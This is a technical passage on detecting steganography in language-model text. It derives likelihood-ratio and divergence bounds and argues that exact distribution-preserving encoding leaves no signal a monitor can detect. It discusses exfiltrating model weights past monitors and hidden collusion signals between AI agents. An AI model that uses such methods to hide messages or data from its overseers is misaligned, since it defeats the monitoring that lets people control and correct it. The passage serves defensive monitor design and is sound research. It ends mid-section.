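In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no test for choosing between two known distributions can beat the likelihood ratio. Suppose the monitor accepts a false alarm rate of at most α. Then the test with the fewest misses flags a text x when

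q(x) / p(x) > τ,

where the threshold τ makes the false alarm rate equal to α. (If many texts have a ratio of exactly τ, the monitor may have to flag some of them at random to use up its whole allowance.)

Flagging a text x adds p(x) to the false alarm rate and q(x) to the share of stegotexts caught. The false alarm rate has a fixed limit, so the monitor should flag texts in decreasing order of q(x)/p(x) until it reaches that limit.

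The proof is short. Let A(x) be 1 if the likelihood-ratio test flags x and 0 if it doesn't, and let B(x) be the same for any rival test with a false alarm rate of at most α. Then for every text,

(A(x) − B(x)) × (q(x) − τ p(x)) ≥ 0.

If q(x) is greater than τ p(x), then A(x) is 1 and neither factor is negative. If q(x) is smaller, then A(x) is 0 and neither factor is positive. Adding this up over all possible texts gives

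(share of stegotexts A catches − share B catches) ≥ τ × (A's false alarm rate − B's false alarm rate) ≥ 0.

The lemma doesn't require the tokens to be independent, and it applies to any competing test, however complex. A large neural network trained on millions of stegotexts is still a rule for deciding which texts to flag, so it can't do better than the likelihood-ratio test. The lemma does require the monitor to know both p and q exactly.

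### Working out q without the key

The scrambled message bits look random to a monitor without the key. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) treats the message as uniformly random bits, on the grounds that compression can remove any structure it has. So the monitor only needs to calculate how often the scheme would produce each token given random bits.

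Under Huffman coding, a token with an ℓ-bit code has probability 2^(−ℓ), as in the earlier example. In real text, the sender builds a new code at every position from the model's probabilities there. The monitor has the same probabilities, so it can build the same code.

Other schemes put tokens into groups. Ding, Chen and colleagues, in *Discop*, describe one called adaptive dynamic grouping (ADG), which splits the vocabulary into 2^k groups with nearly equal total probability. The next k message bits select a group, and the sender then samples a token from that group in the usual way. If a token v belongs to a group with total probability P, then

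q(v) = p(v) × 2^(−k) / P.

The likelihood ratio of a token is therefore 2^(−k)/P, which is the same for every token in its group. In the toy model, the most even split into two groups puts a on its own, with probability 0.60, and b, c and d together, with 0.40. Message bits select each group half the time, so a becomes less common and the other three become more common. The divergence D(p||q) is 0.029 bits per token. A real vocabulary has many more tokens, so the groups' probabilities can be much closer to equal.

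Arithmetic coding treats the message as one long number and writes the tokens whose intervals contain it. *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Ziegler, Deng and Rush, 2019) used it with a language model by running the usual compression method backwards, turning a random message into words. For this scheme, the monitor can calculate q by counting the messages that lead to a token. In an example from *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, which uses a close relative of arithmetic coding, the message has 16 bits and the first token has a probability of 0.65 under the model. Of the 65,536 possible messages, 42,599 lead to that token, so q is 0.650009.

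If one secret choice affects the whole text, the monitor must calculate the probability of the whole text under each possible choice and then average the results. In the example with four equally likely tokens, if the key selects one pair of tokens for the sender to use throughout, there are six possible pairs. Averaged over all six, each token has a probability of 1/4 at every position, so averaging token by token gives a likelihood ratio of 1. But a 20-token text that contains exactly two of the four tokens has a probability of 2⁻²⁰ under one pair and zero under the other five. Averaging these whole-text probabilities makes q equal to 2⁻²⁰/6, while p is 2⁻⁴⁰, so the likelihood ratio is about 175,000.

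Real keys have too many possible values for the monitor to try them all. But if the scheme uses its key to make a fresh pseudorandom choice at every step, those choices look independent to anyone without the key, so the token-by-token average is correct.

### The Huffman example token by token

The table compares Huffman coding with ordinary sampling in the toy model. The last column shows what each token contributes to the centred perplexity test.

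| Token | p | q | q/p | log₂(q/p), bits | Surprisal minus entropy, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.83 | −0.26 | −0.80 |
| b | 0.20 | 0.250 | 1.25 | +0.32 | +0.79 |
| c | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.83 | −0.26 | +1.20 |
| d | 0.05 | 0.125 | 2.50 | +1.32 | +2.79 |

Each token uses fresh message bits, so the monitor can add the logarithms. The text "a a c b a" scores −0.73 bits, a likelihood ratio of 0.60, which is very weak evidence that the text is ordinary. Most of the evidence for a hidden message comes from d, and one d slightly outweighs five a's.

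The perplexity test wrongly counts c as evidence of a hidden message because c is a fairly unlikely token. This sender writes c less often than the model would, so the likelihood ratio correctly counts it as evidence against a hidden message.

For ordinary text, the average score per token is −D(p||q), or −0.067 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.394. For stegotext it is +D(q||p), or +0.081 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.530. By the same calculation as for perplexity, 1% false alarms and 1% misses require

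n = [2.33 × (0.394 + 0.530) / (0.067 + 0.081)]² ≈ 211 tokens.

The one-sided perplexity test needed about 320, so a monitor that knows the scheme needs a third less text. At this length the right threshold is close to zero bits, which means the monitor flags text that is more probable under q than under p.

A monitor needs stronger evidence when hidden messages are rare. If one text in a thousand is a stegotext, the likelihood ratio has to reach about 1,000, or 10 bits, before a text is as likely as not to contain a hidden message. For a Huffman stegotext, the log-likelihood ratio grows by 0.081 bits per token on average, so reaching 10 bits takes about 120 tokens.

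The advantage over perplexity can be larger in real text. At positions where a careful sender hides nothing and samples normally, q equals p and the log ratio is zero. These positions add no noise to the likelihood-ratio score, but the perplexity test still includes them.

### Stein's lemma

Stein's lemma describes how fast the miss rate falls as the text gets longer. If the monitor holds the false alarm rate fixed and uses the likelihood-ratio test, then for long texts

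miss rate ≈ 2^(−n D(p||q)).

How often the monitor misses stegotext depends on an average over ordinary text, because ordinary text determines the threshold. Long ordinary texts score close to −n D(p||q) bits, so the threshold must be near that value. A much lower threshold would flag almost all of them, and a much higher one would cause needless misses. A missed stegotext therefore scores below about −n D(p||q), which means its probability under q is at most about 2^(−n D(p||q)) times its probability under p. The probabilities under p of all such texts add up to at most 1, so their probabilities under q add up to at most about 2^(−n D(p||q)).

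To get 1% misses, n D(p||q) must equal log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. For the Huffman scheme this gives about 100 tokens, less than half of the 211 calculated above. The lemma gives only the leading term, and ignores the random variation in the scores of ordinary texts. To keep false alarms at 1%, the monitor has to raise the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the ordinary mean, to

−n D(p||q) + 2.33 × 0.394 × √n.

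At 100 tokens, the first term is −6.7 bits and the second, which corrects it, is larger in magnitude at +9.2 bits. The true miss rate at that length is about one in six. At 10,000 tokens, the terms are −668 and +92 bits, and the lemma approximates the exponent reasonably well.

There is also a simple rule for getting both error rates down to 1% when q is close to p. In that case D(p||q) and D(q||p) are nearly equal, and the variance of the log ratio is about twice the divergence if both use natural logarithms. Substituting these into the formula for n gives

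n ≈ 15.6 / D(p||q),

with D(p||q) in bits. This is a little over twice the length that Stein's lemma suggests.

### What published divergences imply

In 2023 Ding and colleagues tested several schemes on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. At every step, they measured the divergence between the model's distribution and the one the scheme actually used. For each setting, they prompted the model with the first three sentences of each of 100 film reviews and had it write the next 100 tokens. The 2026 range-coding paper reports the same measurement on GPT-2, with the first ten words of web pages as prompts. Both sets of measurements include Meteor, which scrambles the message with fresh pseudorandom bits at each step and uses the result in place of the sampler's random number.

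The table shows the results without truncation, converted to text lengths with Stein's lemma.

| Year | Scheme | Average D(p\|\|q), bits per token | Tokens for 1% misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Adaptive grouping | 0.0131 | about 500 |
| 2023 | Meteor, unsorted | 0.00000105 | about 6.3 million |
| 2026 | Arithmetic coding | 0.00195 | about 3,400 |
| 2026 | Adaptive grouping | 0.00016 | about 42,000 |
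| 2026 | Meteor, unsorted | 0.0422 | about 160 |

The two sets of measurements point to different schemes as safer. The measured divergence for adaptive grouping was about 80 times lower in 2026 than in 2023, while Meteor's was about 40,000 times higher. The model was the same, so different starting texts are unlikely to explain much of this. The numbers probably reflect the particular programs tested more than the schemes themselves. Truncation also made a large difference in the 2023 tests. With top-p set to 0.80, Meteor's divergence rose to 0.051 bits per token, enough for a 1% miss rate after about 130 tokens. A monitor should therefore derive q from the code the sender is likely to run rather than from a paper's description of the scheme.

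Averaging can also obscure a few very revealing positions. In that truncated Meteor test, the largest divergence at a single step was 8.28 bits, more than the other 99 tokens of a typical 100-token text would contribute combined.

Some senders accept some divergence from the model's distribution so they can hide more. *OD-Stega* (Huang, Just and colleagues, 2024) looks for the distribution q with the highest entropy within a given divergence of the model's own distribution p, and proves that raising the temperature is the best solution. It limits D(q||p) at each position to a constant C times the model's entropy there. The method could hide about 20% more bits with C at 0.01 and up to 55% more with C at 0.05.

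A higher temperature T makes q(v) proportional to p(v)^(1/T), so the log ratio of a token is

log₂(q/p) = (1 − 1/T) × surprisal − constant.

In the toy model, where the distribution never changes, this means the perplexity test is the likelihood-ratio test. It is the best possible test against this sender. The monitor doesn't need to know T, because every T above 1 ranks texts of the same length in the same order. In real text the temperature and the constant vary by position, so the best test gives some tokens more weight than others.

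Huang and colleagues tested three trained classifiers on texts of 25 tokens. When C was below 0.01, each classifier labeled more than half of the stegotexts as ordinary. This may be due more to the length of the texts than to the classifiers. If the model's entropy averages 3 bits per token, setting C to 0.01 gives a divergence of 0.03 bits per token, or 0.75 bits for the whole text. Even the likelihood-ratio test, set to a 1% false-alarm rate, would detect only about one in ten of these texts. It would need about 520 tokens to bring both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate to 1%.

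Knowing the model also helps when the monitor doesn't calculate the exact ratio. *STEALTH* (Fleshman, 2026) tested detectors on arithmetic coding with 12-bit precision, which rounds each probability to a multiple of 1/4,096. Three models generated the comments on news articles that carried the messages. The best classifier that saw only the text had AUCs of 0.515, 0.570 and 0.585, barely better than guessing. Classifiers that also used statistics from the sender's model, such as each token's log-probability and rank, detected the scheme on all three models, with an AUC of up to 0.67. A monitor that knew about the 12-bit rounding could have calculated q directly, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma its likelihood-ratio test would have done at least as well.

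Fleshman also ran a test much closer to a true likelihood ratio. Some senders run the model with 64-bit arithmetic so that the receiver can reproduce their probabilities, while ordinary text comes from the 16-bit version. The monitor can score each comment with both versions and add up the log ratios of the two probabilities. The difference is far too small to detect in one comment, but with enough comments the monitor could reject the 16-bit version as the source at the 5% significance level.

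### When the monitor doesn't know the scheme

More often, the monitor will have a list of possible schemes. Yan and colleagues count 148 published methods of hiding messages in text. A monitor can average the distributions of all K schemes on its list,

q_mix(x) = (q₁(x) + q₂(x) + … + q_K(x)) / K,

and use q_mix in the likelihood ratio. If the sender uses one of these schemes, q_mix(x) is at least 1/K times the probability under that scheme. Not knowing which scheme it is therefore costs at most log₂ K bits of evidence per text. For 148 schemes this is 7.2 bits, which a Huffman stegotext makes up in about 90 tokens.

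The monitor can set a threshold for this test without simulating anything. The average of q_mix(x)/p(x) over ordinary texts is 1, because multiplying each ratio by p(x) and summing gives the total probability under q_mix, which is 1. So at most 1% of ordinary texts can have a ratio of 100 or more. With this threshold, the monitor needs roughly 370 tokens for a 1% miss rate if it knows the sender uses Huffman coding, and roughly 510 if Huffman coding is one of 148 possibilities. The first figure is well above 211 because the bound is conservative. However, the monitor can also check the ratio after every token and stop as soon as it reaches 100, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm on ordinary text is still at most 1%.

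The generalised likelihood ratio instead uses the scheme on the list that makes the text most probable. Taking the maximum makes ordinary text more likely to get a high ratio by chance, so the same guarantee requires a threshold K times as high. Any text that passes this threshold would also have a ratio of at least 100 in the averaged test. The maximum is more useful when the unknown is a number, such as a temperature, because the monitor can search for the value that fits best. The monitor can also average over a range of values, which typically lowers the log-ratio by about ½ log₂ n bits per unknown number compared with using the best fit, or 6.6 bits for a text of n = 10,000 tokens.

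None of this helps much if the real scheme isn't on the list and doesn't resemble anything that is. Suppose the monitor tests for q but the text comes from some other distribution, s. The average log ratio per token is then

D(s||q‖p) = D(s||p) − D(s||q),

which is positive only if s is closer to q than to p. A hundred a's in a row is an extreme example. The centred perplexity test gave this text a Z of −7.6, but the likelihood ratio for Huffman coding is about 2⁻²⁶, so a monitor using only that test would pass it as ordinary. The general tests are still worth running alongside the specific ones.

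### Messages in a small share of the tokens

A sender can also reduce the divergence by using only some of the tokens. Suppose the key selects a random fraction r of the positions to carry the message, and the sender samples normally everywhere else. The monitor can't tell which positions those are, so from its point of view each token comes from

q_r = (1 − r) p + r q.

One might expect the divergence to fall in proportion to r, but it falls roughly as r². Expanding the logarithm in D(p||q_r) produces a term proportional to r, which contains the sum of q(v) − p(v) over all tokens. That sum is zero, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The next term is the first that remains:

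D(p||q_r) ≈ r² / (2 ln 2) × Σ_v (q(v) − p(v))² / p(v).

For Huffman coding in the toy model, this is 0.105 r² bits per token when r is small. The table shows how much a sender can hide before the likelihood-ratio test's false-positive and false-negative rates both fall to 1%.

| Share of tokens used | D(p\|\|q_r), bits per token | Tokens the monitor needs | Message bits hidden by then |
|---|---|---|---|
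| All | 0.067 | 211 | about 370 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.00098 | about 15,700 | about 2,700 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.00001 | about 1.5 million | about 26,000 |

A sender who hides data in one token in 100 instead of one in 10 can safely hide nearly ten times as much, but needs almost 100 times as much text. The amount a sender can safely hide therefore grows only with the square root of the text's length.

*Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011) proves this square-root law for digital media such as images. In the simplest version, the innocent data are independent bits, and the sender replaces a fraction of them with bits in which 1 appears at a different rate. If that fraction shrinks more slowly than 1/√n as the number of bits n grows, a warden can eventually detect the message with as few errors as desired just by counting the ones. If it shrinks faster, the total divergence tends to zero and no detector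 can do much better than guessing. Filler extends the result to data in which each element depends on the one before. In an experiment on JPEG images, the largest message that kept a detector's error rate at 10% grew as the size of the image to the power 0.53, close to the predicted 0.5. A sender can raise the limit slightly, from √n to about √n log n, by also encoding information in the choice of which elements to change.

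The law makes it hard for an attacker to smuggle out a model's weights with an inexact scheme. With the toy model's figures, the sender can hide about 21√n bits in n tokens before the monitor's error rates fall to 1%. That is less than 3 megabytes in a trillion tokens of traffic, while a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 100 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. This estimate assumes that the monitor knows the scheme, pools all the traffic and has an almost perfect reference distribution. At that volume, the encoding would change the token probabilities by only about a millionth, and small numerical errors in p could easily hide such a change. The law doesn't apply to schemes with zero divergence, for which the hidden message can grow in proportion to the length of the text.

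## Why exact distribution-preserving encoding leaves no signal

The monitor's tests can detect a scheme only if it makes some texts more or less probable than ordinary sampling would. With distribution-preserving encoding, every possible text has the same probability under the stegotext distribution q as under the reference distribution p. A monitor that has only the text and the model can then do no better than guess, however much computing power it has.

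### The proof

Let A(x) be the probability that a test flags the text x. For most tests this is always 0 or 1, but a test may also leave some decisions to chance. Averaging A(x) over ordinary texts gives the false alarm rate, and averaging it over stegotexts gives the share of hidden messages that the test catches:

false alarm rate = Σ_x p(x) A(x)

share of stegotexts caught = Σ_x q(x) A(x)

If q(x) = p(x) for every x, the two sums are identical term by term, so a test with a 1% false alarm rate catches only 1% of stegotexts. This holds however the test arrives at A(x), whether by the centred perplexity test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a neural network trained on a billion stegotexts, or a human reader's judgement.

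The likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) is 1 for every text the model can produce. Even the best possible test therefore gives every text the same score, so no test does better than flagging texts at random.

Under exact distribution-preserving encoding, any score has an AUC of exactly 1/2, if ties count as half. A random stegotext and a random ordinary text come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the higher score.

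Reading a text also gives the monitor no reason to change its estimate of the odds that the text hides a message. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading are the odds before reading times the likelihood ratio, which is 1. Suppose again that 100 texts out of 100,000 carry a message. A test with 1% false alarms would flag about 999 ordinary texts and one stegotext, which is about what the monitor would get by picking 1,000 texts at random.

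### The whole text has to match

If the scheme matches the model's next-token probabilities at every position, including the probability that the text ends there, it also matches the model's probabilities for whole texts.

An encoding that matches only each token's overall frequency can still be detected. The earlier scheme in which a key selects one pair of tokens for the whole text matches those frequencies, but a monitor can detect it from a few tokens. If the monitor pools many texts, q has to equal p for the whole collection, because a sender who reuses key material might write texts that are individually ordinary but too similar to each other.

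A small average divergence isn't enough either. Cachin's definition of perfect security requires zero divergence, but *Perfectly Secure Steganography* notes that he used a looser version for random processes. That version requires only that the divergence divided by the length of the text tends to zero as the text grows.

A scheme can meet this requirement and still be easy to detect. Suppose a sender in the toy model uses Huffman coding for a fraction n^(−1/4) of the tokens in an n-token text. By the earlier approximation, the divergence per token is 0.105/√n bits, which tends to zero as n grows, but the total is 0.105√n bits, which grows without limit. In a text of a million tokens, the sender would use Huffman coding for about one token in 32, and the monitor would have about 105 bits of evidence.

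### Cachin's bound

Real schemes may come very close to p without matching it exactly. Cachin also defined a weaker kind of security for this case, which *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates. A system is ε-secure if D(p||q) is less than ε, where p and q are distributions over everything that the monitor reads.

Take any test, with false alarm rate α and miss rate β. Cachin's bound is

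d(α, β) = α log₂(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α) / β) ≤ ε.

The left side is also a KL divergence, but between two distributions with only two outcomes, "flag" and "pass". The detector flags ordinary text with probability α and stegotext with probability 1 − β.

The bound holds because sorting texts into two piles can only lose information. The flagged texts have a total probability of α under p and 1 − β under q. A standard result, the log-sum inequality, implies that

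Σ_flagged p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)) ≥ α log₂(α / (1 − β)).

The same inequality holds for the texts that pass, with 1 − α and β in place of α and 1 − β. Adding the two inequalities gives D(p||q) on the left and d(α, β) on the right.

If ε is zero, d(α, β) must also be zero, which happens only when α = 1 − β. The test then detects stegotexts at the same rate as it raises false alarms, as the direct proof showed. If ε is small but positive, the bound limits how far apart these two rates can be. For example, a test that never raises a false alarm must miss at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of stegotexts.

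A similar bound applies to the AUC. The total variation distance δ between p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of texts. A test's catch rate can therefore exceed its false alarm rate by at most δ. This means that the ROC curve is never more than δ above the diagonal, and the area under it is at most 1/2 + δ. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, combines this with Pinsker's inequality, which limits δ in terms of the divergence, to get

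AUC ≤ 1/2 + √(ε/2).

The proposition doesn't give a unit for ε, but this form of Pinsker's inequality is the one for nats. With ε in bits, the last term becomes √(ε ln 2 / 2), as in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*. Using bits in Denamganaï's formula would still give a valid bound, but would make the permitted excess over 1/2 about 20% too large.

The table shows what both bounds allow.

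| ε for everything the monitor reads, bits | Most stegotexts a test with 1% false alarms can catch | Upper bound on AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 1.4% | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 9.8% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 53% | none (the formula exceeds 1) |

These are upper limits, and the best test against a particular scheme may do much worse. *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Steganography in Multimedia* (2022) uses the total variation distance δ to find the monitor's average error when stegotext and ordinary text are equally common. The best test then misclassifies (1 − δ)/2 of the texts, which is half of them if ε is zero and at least 47% if ε is 0.01 bits.

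The sender has to keep ε small for all the traffic combined. Suppose a scheme has a divergence of 0.00001 bits per token and uses fresh key material throughout. A single text of 1,000 tokens has an ε of 0.01 bits and is practically safe. But 100,000 such texts have a combined ε of 1,000 bits, and neither bound then protects the sender. If the divergence is exactly zero, the total stays at zero however much text the monitor collects.

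### Why such encoding is possible

A hidden message doesn't have to change the text. One of Cachin's examples, which involves Bible verses, shows why. In a version with simplified numbers, two prisoners may send each other one verse a day, and the warden knows that they pick it at random from a numbered list of 16,384 verses. To pick a verse, a prisoner flips a coin 14 times and reads the result as a binary number, because 14 flips have 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible results.

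The sender now replaces the coin flips with a 14-bit message. The prisoners share a random, single-use 14-bit key, and the sender encrypts the message by reversing each bit where the key has a 1. For any message, each of the 16,384 verses results from exactly one key. All keys are equally likely, so all verses are too, just as they were with the coin. The receiver looks up the verse's number, reverses the same bits and reads the message.

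Every message leads to the same uniform distribution over verses, so the warden would learn nothing even by guessing the message correctly. The sender is therefore safe even in the game Hopper and colleagues defined, where the warden chooses the messages.

The same argument works for a language model. Sampling is a fixed procedure that turns random numbers into text. Call this procedure g, with the weights, prompt and sampling settings built in, and call the random numbers U. Ordinary text is g(U), so p is simply the distribution of g(U). Now suppose that the sender replaces U with an encrypted message W that has the same distribution as U. For any set S of texts,

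Pr[g(W) ∈ S] = Pr[W ∈ g⁻¹(S)] = Pr[U ∈ g⁻¹(S)] = Pr[g(U) ∈ S],

where g⁻¹(S) is the set of random numbers that lead to a text in S. The left side is the probability of S under q and the right side is its probability under p, so q equals p. The only assumption about the message is that W and U have the same distribution, which the middle step uses. (In practice, encryption with a short key produces bits that only look random, and computers round their numbers, so real programs approximate this ideal.)

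The proof doesn't guarantee that the receiver can read the whole message. Many different random numbers lead to the same text, so the text reveals only part of W. But researchers have found ways to make the hidden part recoverable without changing the distribution. Yan and colleagues describe several such methods for language models. They also describe a 2023 result that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, which is a joint distribution of messages and texts in which each, taken separately, keeps its original distribution. The text can therefore depend strongly on the message, while the monitor, who sees only the text, still sees text distributed according to p.

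A perfectly secure sender can also get close to the entropy limit on hidden bits. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) derives this limit from Cachin's definition, and *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a construction that approaches it as the text gets longer, for sources in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones.

Exact encoding lets an attacker who wants to smuggle out a model's weights hide far more data. At the toy model's entropy of 1.53 bits per token, a trillion tokens could hide up to about 190 gigabytes, more than enough for a 100-gigabyte model. An inexact scheme based on Huffman coding could safely hide less than 3 megabytes in the same traffic. The company can still reduce the maximum by letting the server send less text, or less random text.

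### Why the weights don't help

The monitor's advantage over other readers is that it can compute p. But this kind of sender produces stegotext that also follows p, so computing p more accurately only confirms that the text is a plausible sample from the model, which is true of both ordinary text and stegotext.

The same goes for anything else the monitor can work out from the text and the model. It could examine the network's internal activations on the text, or study the full source code of the encoding scheme. Neither would change the two sums in the proof, because every such calculation is another way of choosing A(x). Anwar and colleagues therefore treat detection from the message alone as impossible when a scheme is perfectly secure.

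The monitor would need information about how this particular text was produced or used, such as the key, the seed or the receiver's behaviour after reading it. Denamganaï's experiment shows how the receiver's behaviour can provide evidence that the text does not. AI agents traded in a simulated market, and a script wrote one seller's remarks, choosing at random whether each would begin with S or L. In some markets, a partner had private instructions to hold its price after an S and lower it after an L. The remarks had the same distribution whether or not the partner knew this code, so no monitor could have told from them in which markets the partner knew it.

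Denamganaï then replayed the partner's logged prompts with the remark reworded, and did the same with an uninvolved copy of the partner's model. The test measured how much the rewording changed each agent's actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The partner's score exceeded the copy's by 0.59 when the sellers used the code, and the difference was −0.01 when they shared a reward but had no code. A separate monitor that read only the scripted remarks detected no collusion in any of the 50 markets. That is weaker evidence, because it also detected none when the seller openly announced its pricing plans. The behavioural test requires the monitor to have the receiver's prompts and be able to rerun them, which is unlikely if an attacker is decoding stolen weights on a private computer.

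The weights also removed what used to be the sender's main obstacle. If the prisoners had always chosen verses to suit the day's events, a random verse would look out of place, and the sender would have to imitate their usual taste exactly. Cachin's result depends on a perfect simulation of innocent text, and he told Quanta Magazine in 2023 that this isn't feasible for text written by people (*Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media*). Jessica Fridrich, who studies hidden data in digital media, said much the same about photographs and other media made by people.

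*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* uses the triangle inequality to separate this difficulty from the encoding itself:

distance(usual text, stegotext) ≤ distance(usual text, model) + distance(model, stegotext).

If the usual text is human writing, even perfectly encoded stegotext differs from it as much as the model's ordinary output does. On a company's server, the usual text comes from the model itself, so an encoding that preserves the model's distribution produces stegotext with the same distribution as the usual text. Instead of imitating a person, the sender only has to sample from the model correctly, which anyone with the weights can do.

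### Trained classifiers on a zero-divergence scheme

The proof doesn't need experimental support, but experiments can reveal mistakes in a program meant to implement it. In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, Ruiyi Yan and Yugo Murawaki tested a scheme designed to have zero divergence at every step. With each of GPT-2, OPT-1.3b and Llama-2-7b, they generated 5,000 pairs of an ordinary text and a stegotext of the same length. They trained classifiers on 60% of the data, tuned them on 20% and tested them on the other 20%. The classifiers were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that researchers often adapt for classifying text.

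| Classifier | GPT-2 | OPT-1.3b | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 49.3% | 48.1% | 49.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 51.1% | 50.1% | 51.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 48.9% | 52.6% | 47.7% |

The average accuracy is 49.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. If each test set contained 2,000 texts, chance would typically move a result by about 1.1 percentage points, so the spread is roughly what guessing would produce. The classifiers did no better on SparSamp, another scheme designed to have zero divergence, with accuracies between 47.6% and 51.8%. Three people who judged a mixture of 250 stegotexts and 250 ordinary texts from each model were right between 46.6% and 50.6% of the time.

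These results are consistent with zero divergence but can't establish it. Fleshman's text-only classifiers also did little better than guessing on arithmetic coding with 12-bit rounding, even though that scheme leaves a trace. Yan and Murawaki didn't report their classifiers' accuracy on an inexact scheme, so it is unclear how large a distortion those classifiers would have detected. The classifiers also didn't have the sender's token probabilities, which would have made small distortions easier to detect.

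Both texts in a pair had the same length, so the classifiers couldn't use length to tell them apart. Length is a possible clue because a sender might stop writing when the message runs out instead of when the model would end the text. The individual tokens could then follow p exactly even though the complete texts did not.

### Does a hidden message make a text more complex?

A recent theorem seems to contradict all this. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, K, is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, considers a sender who takes an original text M₁ and rewrites it as M₂, which has the same meaning but also carries a hidden message P. The theorem states that

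K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n),

where n is the combined length of the two texts and the last term is a small correction. If every hidden message makes the text more complex, it would seem that a good enough measure of complexity could reveal it.

The proof relies on recovering both P and M₁ from the rewritten text. The receiver's decoder, a fixed program, extracts P, and Shportko argues that M₁ is also recoverable because the texts have the same meaning. A text from which one can recover two unrelated things must contain at least as much information as both together.

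That last point is sound, but knowing what a text means doesn't normally let anyone recover its exact wording. Shportko's definition assumes that a description of the shared meaning is enough to reconstruct either text with only a constant number of extra bits. In everyday language, the same meaning can be worded in a great many ways, and identifying the wording used takes information that the meaning doesn't supply. The inequality therefore applies only to schemes that preserve enough of the original to reconstruct it, a much narrower class than rewriting in general.

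The more important difference is that ordinary sampling has no original text, so the monitor has to distinguish a stegotext from a fresh sample, which is already full of random choices. In the toy model, 100 tokens have an average total surprisal of 153 bits. Given the model, the shortest description of a typical sample is about that long, because random choices can't be specified more briefly. If the sender hides 150 bits in a text of this length, the encrypted message replaces random numbers that the sampler would have used anyway, so the shortest description of the stegotext is also about 153 bits long.

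Kolmogorov complexity is another score that depends on the text. No program can compute it for every text, but even a monitor given its exact value would have an AUC of 1/2 if q equals p. Hiding a message would have to raise complexity at temperature zero, where the model has only one ordinary answer to each prompt. But the entropy there is also zero, so perfectly secure encoding can't hide anything.

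Shportko also reports an experiment with 300 passages of one to six sentences, based on excerpts from the novel *The Three-Body Problem*. A language model rewrote each sentence to suggest one of eight colours, hiding three bits per sentence. Binoculars then scored each passage by dividing its log-perplexity under one model by a baseline computed from two related models. Encoded passages averaged 1.649, and paraphrases of them averaged 1.338. The average difference was about five times its standard error (paired t-test, t = 5.11), so chance alone is very unlikely to explain it.

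The experiment compared encoded texts with paraphrases of those texts, and included no originals or fresh samples from the model. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and its rewriting may have made the text more predictable whether or not it removed a message. Paraphrasing unencoded passages would have tested this, but the experiment didn't include any. The paraphrases also kept much of the message. A decoder identified the right colour for 54.8% of their sentences, compared with 95.7% before paraphrasing and 12.5% by chance.

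The colour scheme doesn't try to preserve a model's distribution, though Shportko acknowledges that systems with zero divergence exist for some kinds of source. In one example, the scheme adds the word "bloodshed" to a sentence about finishing a project after months of effort, to suggest red. A model asked for an ordinary version of that sentence would very rarely choose the word, so a monitor could reasonably expect a perplexity test to detect it.

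## Traces left by inexact encoding and finite keys

The proof that exact encoding leaves no signal assumes that the sender's number has the same distribution as the sampler's random number. Real programs often violate this assumption because they round probabilities, drop rare tokens, reuse random bits, or stop writing when the message runs out. They also stretch a short key into a long stream of bits that only looks random. Some of these shortcuts would be detectable in a single answer, and others only across billions of answers.

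### Rounding

In the earlier range-coding example, 42,599 of the 65,536 possible 16-bit messages lead to a token with a probability of 0.65. An exact share would be 42,598.4 messages, so rounding makes the token too likely by δ = 0.0000092. If all the other tokens count as one alternative, the divergence is

D(p||q) ≈ δ² / (2 ln 2 × 0.65 × 0.35) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits,

or about 3 ten-billionths of a bit. By the rule n ≈ 15.6/D, the likelihood-ratio test would need about 59 billion such tokens. A text has only one first token, so the monitor would have to read 59 billion texts.

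The distortion grows later in the text because each token rules out some of the possible messages. After tokens with a total surprisal of s bits, only about 2^(16−s) messages remain, and every probability has to be a multiple of one over that number. Suppose five messages remain in the toy model, numbered 0 to 4. Token a gets 0, 1 and 2, b gets 3, c gets 4, and d gets nothing. The probability of c rises from 0.15 to 0.20, and d can't appear at all. A monitor that knows the scheme can follow this narrowing with its own copy of the model. If d were impossible at one such step in every text, the monitor would need only about 90 texts to detect the hidden messages, because the chance that 90 ordinary texts all lack d at that step is less than 1%.

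Longer messages spread the distortion over more symbols but don't remove it. *Distribution-Preserving Steganography Based on Text-to-Speech Generative Models* (2018) calculates that arithmetic coding uses, on average, less than two bits more than the surprisal of an entire sequence. This also keeps the divergence of the whole sequence below two bits, so the divergence per symbol tends to zero as the sequence grows, which the paper calls asymptotically perfect security. But even one bit of divergence per message would soon add up for a monitor that reads many messages.

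*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* reports much smaller distortions for plain range coding. With 128-bit messages on GPT-2, the average divergence was 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits per token and the maximum was 5.7 × 10⁻¹². These figures can't describe the last steps, where only a handful of possible messages are left to cover about 50,000 tokens, so nearly all the tokens have no message assigned to them. The paper probably treated the message as a continuous quantity when measuring divergence.

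### Tokens the program never writes

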